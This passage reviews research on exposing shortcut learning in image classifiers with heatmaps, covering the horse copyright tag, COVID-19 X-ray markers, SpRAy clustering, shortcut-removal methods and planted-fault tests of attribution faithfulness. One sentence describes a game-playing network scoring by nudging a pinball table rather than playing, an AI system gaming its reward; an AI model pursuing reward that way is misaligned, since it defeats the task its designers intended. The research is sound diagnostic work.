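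Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the fault to the classifier's design and its training data. The Fisher vector classifier summarises the whole image and seven parts of it separately, so the linear model can give special weight to patterns in the bottom left. The dataset was small and uniform, and many of the horse pictures without a tag came from show-jumping events. For those pictures, the classifier learned to rely on the hurdles. The neural network had already learned from ImageNet what zebras and sorrel horses look like, so it needed such clues less.

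Researchers call a model like this a Clever Hans, after a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

Anyone can see that a copyright tag isn't part of a horse, but other findings are less clear-cut. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Relying on water is reasonable for sorting holiday photographs but dangerous for inspecting ships in dry dock. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that had learned to play a pinball video game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, because the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch. This is a clever strategy in the video game, but on a real pinball machine so much nudging would soon end the turn.

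### Spectral relevance analysis

A fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so a person who opened ten heatmaps at random would have about an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If only 1% had a tag, that chance would be about 90%. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class before anyone looks at them.

1. The software computes a heatmap for every image in the class, using LRP.
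2. It shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the attributions within each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. It builds a similarity graph. Each heatmap is a point, and a line joins two points if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other. The researchers set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 7 for 1,000 images.
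4. It divides the graph into clusters that have many lines inside them and few between them.
5. A person inspects the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decides whether their common feature is a sensible basis for the answer.

The fourth step, spectral clustering, also suggests how many clusters there are. Let $W$ be a table with a 1 wherever a line joins two heatmaps and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be a table with each heatmap's number of lines on the diagonal and a 0 elsewhere. The software computes the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, which describe how well connected the graph is. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate clusters.

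Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with lines joining every pair within a group and none between the groups. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros show that there are two clusters. If one line joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is zero, but the large jump from 0.44 to 3 after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such jumps, using a version of $L$ that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

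SpRAy grouped the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures into four clusters. In one, the heatmaps marked horses and riders, and in another they marked hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two they marked the tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other. When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps, they found only one cluster, so the four clusters reflected how the classifier worked and not simply which photographs looked alike.

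SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the more reliable model. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded other pictures by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was usually plain blue, and one cluster of heatmaps showed that the network relied on it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

The researchers, who were specialists in heatmaps, had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the padding. Such misses are rarely recorded, and this one is known only because a second method found the fault. To measure how often people miss faults, researchers have to plant the faults themselves. In these tests, people often overlook faults they were not told about.

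### Exploring the clusters in ViRelAy

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source programs for this kind of analysis. Zennit computes the attributions, CoRelAy shrinks and clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. CoRelAy stores its intermediate results, so a user can try another clustering method without starting again.

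The centre of ViRelAy's screen shows a map with a point for each image. The map is often a t-SNE plot, which is designed to place images with similar heatmaps close together. The points' colours show the clusters, and a graph beside the map shows the eigenvalues. When the user selects points, their images appear at the bottom of the screen as photographs, heatmaps, or heatmaps laid over grey versions of the photographs.

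*Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, part of ViRelAy's online guide, takes the user through the horse case. The user first compares the maps of different classes. The points for birds form one even cloud, while those for horses form several small islands. Pointing at a dot in a drop-shaped island brings up its photograph, but a single photograph may not explain why the island exists. The user then draws a line around the island to see many of its photographs together, and finds a copyright notice at the bottom of each. Finally, the user switches on the heatmaps. The notices are bright red and yellow, which means they counted towards "horse". The animals have little or no colour, except for a few in blue, which counted against it. The photographs in the other islands have slightly different notices.

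In this example, the automatic clusters helped little, and the guide advises the user to look for islands on the map instead. The discovery therefore depended on which display the user chose and on someone deciding that an island was worth opening.

The guide also suggests that the even cloud for birds reflects a robust strategy, but the classifier's average precision for birds was only 45.9, far below its score for horses. An even cloud shows that the heatmaps resemble each other, which would also happen if the classifier used the same shortcut on every image.

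Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the horse tag was already known, so the walk-through doesn't show that a newcomer would discover it. They also tested a planted fault, using ten two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. In each task, they added a grey 2-by-2-pixel square to the top left corner of half the training images of one class. They trained one set of models on the altered training sets and another on the original ones. In the test images, they put the square on the other class. The models that had seen the square in training did consistently worse, which confirmed that they had learned to rely on it.

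The researchers then checked whether SpRAy could flag the faulty models. They calculated how cleanly the clusters of heatmaps separated, which earlier work had used as a weak sign of a shortcut. In some tasks, this score was considerably higher for the faulty models, but the difference was less consistent than the drop in accuracy. A user who relied on the score alone could miss a faulty model. The test involved no human users, so it does not show how many people would have noticed the square after opening the clusters.

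### COVID-19 models and the edges of the X-ray

Judging a heatmap of a chest X-ray takes more knowledge than judging one of a horse. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from scientific articles and websites, and their 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the disease.

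The first warning came from an ordinary test rather than a heatmap. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. Simpler networks had the same problem. The loss persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

Heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters labelling the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between sources. They also marked the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the positive source. A computer scientist might accept a heatmap that marks the diaphragm, because the diaphragm is part of the body. DeGrave and colleagues compared the marked areas with those that radiologists routinely check for COVID-19, and concluded that the networks were probably responding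 to differences in how the patients were positioned.

They tested this by editing X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the letter markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the patient without COVID-19, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient, which divides them by nearly 280.

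As a control, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their reported p-values, no random swap lowered the infected patient's score as much as swapping the marker did, and about four raised the healthy patient's score as much. If the network had reacted only to the editing, the random patches would have had a similar effect. In another test, the researchers moved a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the X-ray, where they tended to appear in the positive images. The log odds rose by 6.57, far more than for most random patches.

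Some of these shortcuts may also work in other hospitals. The Spanish data showed a similar difference in positioning between infected and healthy patients. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had passed through the body, in images from both countries. If more men than women have the disease everywhere, a network can score above chance in a new hospital by recognising men. A good result in a new hospital therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, and examining the model's reasons can add information that further accuracy tests cannot.

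DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is a reasonable inference, but they measured only that half the performance disappeared in Spain, not how much of the remainder came from shortcuts. Their finding casts doubt on every model trained on such data, but because they trained their own networks instead of examining the published ones, it doesn't prove that any particular published model used the letter markers.

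Heatmaps are less suited to revealing shortcuts that have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports on COVIDx, an open-access collection of COVID-19 X-rays compiled by computer scientists. The study tested whether networks that each detect one kind of shortcut could separate infected patients from the others. They could in COVIDx, using the sharpness and contrast of the images, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole X-ray, including the lungs, so a model that relied on them could produce a heatmap with bright lungs, and a radiologist would have no reason to object.

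### Skin lesions and generated images

One way to reveal such properties is to generate a counterfactual image, a copy of the input changed just enough to alter the model's answer. An expert can compare it with the original to see what changed, such as a colour or a texture, and where.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this approach to audit models that classify photographs of skin. The models' task was to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless or less dangerous lookalikes, according to the published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Generative models produced the counterfactual images, and dermatologists interpreted them.

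In one classifier, the audit found what Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, described to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, as "an incorrect association between melanoma likelihood and hairiness". Dermatologists could easily have missed this fault in a heatmap, because hairs often cross the lesion, where they would expect a bright patch anyway. The fault is much easier to see in two versions of the same lesion with different amounts of hair. A dermatologist still has to judge that hair should not affect the prediction, because a program that generates images cannot determine which differences matter medically.

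A counterfactual image is a changed input, so it tests the model as well as explaining it, but it may change several things at once. The COVID-19 researchers also trained a network to make healthy patients' X-rays look like those of infected patients, and the classifiers reliably changed their answers. But the generated X-rays had cloudier lungs, different letter markers and different edges, so the researchers could not tell from the changed answers which of these mattered. They had to swap only the markers to settle that. The equivalent test for the skin classifier would be to add hair to a photograph and change nothing else.

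### A case of reassurance: epileptic spikes

Some reports use heatmaps to argue that a model is sound. In *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations*, Mouches, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to find epileptic spikes, which are brief bursts of abnormal brain activity between seizures. Locating their source helps doctors plan surgery. The team used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, with 275 sensors. They trained the network on recordings from 59 patients and tested it on ten others. It reached an F1 score of 0.46, where 1 would mean it found every spike and raised no false alarms.

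The researchers made the heatmaps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from ten copies of the recording, each with random noise added. In their examples, all from one test patient, the highest values lie around peaks that appear on neighbouring sensors, where a neurologist would look for a spike. They conclude from this that the network learned the correct features.

The heatmaps probably could not have led to the opposite conclusion, because an epileptic spike is a sharp peak, and any model that responds to sharp peaks will have bright heatmaps in the right places. The heatmaps of the network's false alarms looked much the same. Mouches and colleagues take this as a sign that the task is difficult, because the false alarms closely resemble real spikes. But it could also mean that the network responds to large, steep peaks in general and cannot tell which ones are epileptic.

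Other results in the same paper make this explanation plausible. The researchers built a second model that received only six simple measurements from each sensor, such as the height of the signal and its steepest rise. Its F1 score was 0.44, almost the same as the network's. The doctors who first labelled the recordings had also concentrated on tall, typical spikes, since these are the most useful for finding the source, so a network trained on those labels was likely to learn to rely on height. These results do not prove that it learned the wrong thing, and doctors also look at the height and sharpness of a peak. But the heatmaps cannot distinguish a network that recognises epileptic activity from one that recognises big peaks, because both would mark the same places.

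Changing the recordings could have separated the two. The researchers could have inserted a sharp but harmless signal, such as one from a muscle or the heartbeat, into a quiet stretch and checked whether the network reported a spike. They could also have made a real spike smaller without altering its shape, or moved its peaks to sensors on opposite sides of the head. If the network relied on the pattern neurologists look for, it should ignore the harmless signal, still detect the smaller spike and reject the scattered one. Heatmaps of the missed spikes would also have been informative, because the network missed more than half of all spikes.

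Checking only a few examples can easily give false reassurance. Someone who opened only pictures of riders without a tag might have concluded that the horse classifier was fine too. Confirmation bias makes such a check even less reliable.

### Finding and fixing shortcuts when data are scarce

Once an expert has found a shortcut, the developer has to remove it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five ways to do this. Most of them require the developer to group the training images by their label and by whether they contain the shortcut. The horse case would have four groups: horses with and without a tag, and other pictures with and without one. Very small groups make the shortcut easier to learn. If hardly any of the other pictures have a tag, the model can learn "tag means horse" because that rule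 is rarely wrong on the training images.

Two of the methods don't use explanations. Group DRO trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently handles worst. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the model's last layer, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

The other three methods draw on explanation techniques. P-ClArC looks for the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut, by comparing images of the same class with and without it. If $a$ is the activity for an image, $v$ is that direction (with length 1) and $z$ is the average activity for images without the shortcut, the method replaces $a$ with

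$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - z)$$

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, and the first represents the tag. If $a = (5, 2)$ and $z = (1, 3)$, the result is $(1, 2)$. The tag's value drops to the average for pictures without a tag, and the other value stays the same. This works well only if the model represents the tag separately from the horse. If the two overlap, removing the tag also damages what the model represents about the horse. RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the model with a penalty for being sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds counterfactual images to the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

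Delzer and Bender deliberately chose hard conditions like those in medicine. They used artificial and real images, little training data and very strong shortcuts. The shortcuts were just as strong in the validation images, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. They tested each method that needs groups twice, once with the correct groups and once with groups from SpRAy.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved the models most consistently. CFKD is also the only one of the five that doesn't need the images sorted into groups. SpRAy had difficulty when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. It works well on an easy example, in which half the handwritten zeros in a training set are red and all other digits are white. The heatmaps of the zeros then form two neat clusters, one for colour and one for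 shape.

The way SpRAy builds its graph helps explain the difficulty. With 1,000 images, each heatmap is linked to about seven others, so a group of fewer than eight images always has links to images outside it and cannot form a separate cluster. SpRAy also compares heatmaps position by position, so the horse tag produced one cluster for upright pictures and another for wide ones. A shortcut that appeared in a different place in every picture might not form a cluster. Delzer and Bender note that clustering attributions from deeper layers of the model can help, because those layers tend to separate features that overlap in the image.

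Even a successful repair can be hard to recognise. If a validation set of 200 pictures contains only two cars with a tag, one mistake lowers the model's accuracy on that group from 100% to 50%. Delzer and Bender found that a shortage of such examples made choosing between models and adjusting their settings unreliable. A developer may therefore discard the repaired model and keep the faulty one, which scores just as well on pictures where the tag still predicts a horse.

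## Tests with planted faults: whether heatmaps reveal what the model uses

Case reports don't establish how often heatmaps hide a fault. Researchers who plant a fault know what a faithful heatmap should look like, so they can check whether the heatmap shows any sign of the fault and, separately, whether users notice it. Several tests of the heatmap itself need no users.

### Scrambling the model

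The crudest planted fault erases everything the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that hardly changes depends little on what the model learned, so it is useless for finding faults in the model.

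The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. This method is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also failed. Both failed methods draw crisp outlines much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that needs neither a model nor training data. On an X-ray, such a heatmap might trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a reader would find it reassuring because it matches the anatomy.

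Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The ranking of the pixels, from strongest evidence against the class to strongest evidence for it, lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. But in the heatmap of a bird, the bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. The reason is that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's average slope by its brightness. Take four pixels with brightnesses 1, 1, 0 and 0:

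| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope, trained model | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Attribution, trained model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average slope, scrambled model | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Attribution, scrambled model | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A heatmap of absolute values marks the first two pixels in both cases because they are the only bright ones. The scrambling changes their strengths only slightly, and taking absolute values removes the clearest difference, the reversed sign of the first pixel.

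In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. Their network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones, so its heatmaps should look nothing like those of a properly trained network. But Integrated Gradients heatmaps for handwritten digits still showed the shape of the digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate one.

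*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. If an image shows one object on a plain background, a method has little else to mark, whatever the network has learned. The paper uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trains one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the answer, and its heatmaps for the trained networks looked different from those for a random network. The plain gradient did the same, so the modified test doesn't favor either method.

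Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the heatmaps of a new image classifier, finds that they change greatly when the model's weights are scrambled, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion goes too far, because the test can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful. A program that used the model's weights to place random dots would also pass.

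### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers more often check whether heatmaps mark the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. The researchers measured the overlap of the marked areas (IoU) and the hit rate, the share of cases in which the heatmap's strongest point lies inside the outline.

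The two measures can give conflicting results. In one X-ray showing fluid around the lungs, the overlap was only 0.078, but the strongest point was in the right place, so it counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but across the ten findings its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than the radiologists' and its overlap 26.6% worse. These figures cover only X-rays in which the model had detected the finding, so the model's missed diagnoses did not lower them. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

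The model recognised medical devices such as tubes with an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 would be perfect, but the heatmap's strongest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The model may have recognised something that tends to accompany a tube. Or the peak may have missed tubes that the model did use, since many are much thinner than a cell in Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model or the attribution method caused the mismatch.

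*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) shows that the gap remained four years later. On 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches. Radiologists reached 88.8%. On X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals, the networks' rates were 32.7% and 22.4%, respectively. The convolutional network's hit rate for enlarged hearts was 96.4% on X-rays from the hospital where it was trained, but the heart is easy to hit because it is large and near the middle of the image.

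If a model relies on the disease, its heatmaps should hit the marked findings more often when it detects the disease. This was true of the convolutional network, whose hit rate on the American test set rose from 54.1% for all marked findings to 68.7% for those it flagged. For the transformer, the rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1%. Either the transformer often relied on something other than the disease, or Grad-CAM doesn't suit it.

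All these scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites a widely available set of brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict tumour type from areas outside the tumour. Training a model to concentrate its heatmaps on the tumour will raise the hit rate, but the model may still be using the rest of the scan.

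Researchers can measure faithfulness more directly by covering parts of the X-ray. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), the software divides each image into 256 squares, covers them one at a time with the image's average brightness and records how much the model's score changes. It then compares the squares' ranking by that change with their ranking in the heatmap. One new heatmap method agreed better with radiologists when the threshold for overlap was lenient, but not when it was strict. It matched the ranking from the covering test less closely in all three network designs and every training run. A developer who looked only at the radiologists' boxes would have chosen the less faithful heatmap.

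Even well-regarded heatmaps agree only loosely with the covering test. The same paper quotes rank correlations of 0.209 and 0.170 (1 would mean identical rankings) for two ordinary networks that an earlier study had used as examples of success. The covering test is also an erasure check, so the model may be reacting to the grey square itself rather than to the loss of what it hides.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests whether a heatmap overlaps the marked region more than it overlaps boxes that have been shifted, moved far away or resized. It also tests whether the heatmap matches radiologists' outlines and whether covering the highlighted squares changes the model's answer. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all of these tests. The medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, each failed at least one.

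Another solution is to select the test cases more carefully. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) starts with regions that experts have marked and uses an image generator to edit each one. It keeps a case only if the edit shows that the region drives the model's answer. In these cases, a heatmap that misses the region has missed something the model relies on, as well as something the experts marked. But this selection leaves only cases in which the model relied on the region the experts marked. Testing whether heatmaps expose a shortcut requires a model that is known to use one.

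### A tag, stripes and a blur

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To recreate this situation, they trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. They planted three spurious features, each in the training images of a single class: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on the pre-puberty group.

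They then checked that each network had taken the bait. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network chooses for an image $x$ without the tag, $x_{\text{tag}}$ the same image with the tag added, and $j$ the class that carried the tag in training. The spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x_{\text{tag}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose the network puts 200 untagged X-rays into groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 176 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 176/200 = 0.88. The formula leaves out images that the network already placed in the pre-puberty group, because most would stay there with or without the tag. Counting 50 such images would raise the score to 226/250, or about 0.90, without adding evidence that the tag mattered.

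The researchers treated a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the planted features, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class. A network that the tag swayed half the time would fit neither category.

With both kinds of network in hand, they compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 high similarity. They defined three measures:

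- The known-signal measure compares a faulty network's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure covers unknown signals. It compares the faulty network's heatmap for an untagged image with a sound network's heatmap for the same image. A high value is bad, because a user would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' heatmaps for a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the sound network would look faulty.

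The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Known signal: tag | Known signal: blur | Unknown signal: tag | Unknown signal: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

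A user who already suspects the tag can see it in the heatmap, but the blur is hard to see even for someone looking for it. Guided Backpropagation has the best score for a known tag, even though it failed the scrambling test, but it also raises the most false alarms. It probably scores well because a printed tag has sharp edges, which the method marks whether or not the network uses them.

The other methods share this problem to some extent. The researchers also tested sound networks, which ignore the tag, by comparing their heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. For the plain gradient on hand X-rays, the sound network's similarity score was 0.56, close to the faulty network's 0.65. On dog pictures, the sound network scored 0.76 and the faulty one 0.71, so the network that ignored the tag appeared slightly more dependent on it. A heatmap that marks the tag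 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network uses the tag.

The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not alert users to a fault when no tag is visible. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks was between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak or close to weak on their own scale, so the faulty networks' heatmaps did look different. The tag may not have caused that difference, because two networks trained from different starting points may produce different heatmaps anyway. Checking this would also require comparing sound networks with each other. The engineer in the example has only one network and cannot make either comparison.

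The study also tested two kinds of explanation that don't use heatmaps. One, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as the wrist or a particular finger joint. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but missed the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. TCAV therefore gives no information about concepts the user doesn't test.

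The other kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. If an X-ray has a tag and the network relies on it, the most influential training images tend to have tags too. A user has to choose a tagged X-ray to see this. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of influential images that belong to the correct class. That share was higher in the faulty networks, so the check could make them look better than the sound ones.

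### What people did with the explanations

In the second half of the 2022 study, 200 people judged whether a network that identifies dog breeds was ready to use. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the network might rely on spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

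| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were warned and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty network. Heatmaps did slightly better than predictions alone. People who saw heatmaps rated the faulty network one point lower than the sound one, while unwarned people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But the heatmap viewers' 3 for the faulty network is the middle of the scale, and a one-point difference may mean little. Warned people who saw only predictions rated the faulty network higher than the sound one.

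Surprisingly, the warning did not lower the median rating of the faulty network among people who saw heatmaps, even though the known-signal scores suggest that the heatmaps showed the tag. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), offers a possible reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on images of birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network was still 97% accurate when given only the backgrounds. Heatmaps from most of the 15 methods they tried put much of the weight on the background, so they showed a clear sign of the fault.

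The researchers then asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated the networks on the same scale from 1 to 5. The heatmaps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

Participants gave a sound network median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. They gave a network trained on shuffled labels 1, 2 and 1, but mostly cited its wrong predictions as their reason. They rejected a network with a scrambled top layer, and one tested on unfamiliar breeds, for the same reason. They could do this without a heatmap because they knew the dogs' breeds.

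The network that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3. Here the heatmaps did play a part, since most participants said the highlighted area was not where they expected. Some recommended the network anyway. Participants could not investigate a strange heatmap by changing the background and running the network again.

Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may depend less on predictions in a task they cannot do themselves. A quality tester who can tell a beagle from a boxer hardly needs a heatmap to spot a wrong answer. Someone checking a program that predicts heart disease from a photograph of the eye might have only the heatmap to judge by. Radiologists fall between these cases, and neither study tested them.

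### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the measures from the 2022 study are very hard to interpret. To show this, they made artificial heatmaps for simple drawings of hearts and ovals with a planted stripe. The ideal heatmaps marked exactly what each network used, the noisy ones added random noise to this, and the random ones contained only noise.

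| Heatmaps | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | Explainer Divergence Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

Pure noise scores 0.965 on the known-signal measure, which the rule of thumb would count as high similarity. That rule is based partly on a comparison of random images whose similarity was below 0.001. The same scale evidently doesn't apply to different kinds of images, and a score means little without a random heatmap for comparison. The measures also can't compare heatmaps with TCAV or influential images, because each kind of explanation needs its own measure of similarity.

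Their alternative is to train a second network to predict from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. The score is the share of correct predictions, so 0.5 means that the explanations don't help the network distinguish faulty models from sound ones. For each planted feature, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They then trained the second network on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

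The idea comes from information theory. If the second network is as good as it could be, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of explanations are. If faulty and sound models produce the same explanations, the divergence is 0 and the loss is 1 bit, the same as tossing a coin. If their explanations never look alike, the divergence is 1 and the loss is 0. In practice, the second network was rarely good enough for the equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

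Even ideal heatmaps scored only 0.823, because the faulty and sound models' heatmaps were identical by design for images that had no stripe and came from classes that never had it. The second network could only guess on those images.

Real heatmaps carried a surprising amount of information. On flat drawings of shapes, Integrated Gradients scored 0.80 for a planted square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise spread over the whole image. On rendered pictures of three-dimensional objects, it scored at least 0.98 for all three. It scored almost as high on rendered pictures from other classes with no planted feature. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a fault in those heatmaps.

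This contradicts the claim that heatmaps contain no sign of an unknown fault, but it doesn't help a practitioner much. The second network was trained on 140 models, half of which had the fault it was meant to detect. An engineer who could produce 70 models with the same fault would already know what it was. The pictures were also far simpler than an X-ray, and Cardozo and colleagues didn't ask anyone else to look at the heatmaps. Their result doesn't show whether software could learn to recognise faults in general and warn people about them.

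### A white marker in the corner

A recent experiment seems to show that people could see such clues after all. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook largely written by the AI model Claude Sonnet 5, describes a small network that distinguishes cats from cars in tiny photographs. A second network learned from the same photographs, except that every car picture had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in its top left corner.

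| Network | Accuracy, unmarked test images | Accuracy, marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the marker on cars | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The second network had learned the shortcut. The strongest point of its heatmap fell inside the square on 96% of marked images with the plain gradient and on 100% with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps of the network without the planted fault never peaked there.

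The heatmaps also often highlighted the corner when the marker was absent. Grad-CAM did so in 92% of unmarked images and the plain gradient in 56%. A network that detects a white square in that corner stays sensitive to the corner whether or not the square is present, and gradients measure that sensitivity. Birchfield attributes Grad-CAM's advantage to the way it averages gradients over a whole feature map, which smooths out the noise in individual pixels.

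The 2022 study concluded that heatmaps of untagged images do not alert users to a hidden tag. This conclusion and Birchfield's result can both be true because they rest on different measurements. Birchfield knew where the marker had been and counted how often the heatmap's peak fell inside those 25 pixels. The 2022 study compared whole heatmaps, and a bright spot in one corner may have little effect on their overall similarity. The low similarity scores for untagged images are also compatible with a visible difference between the networks.

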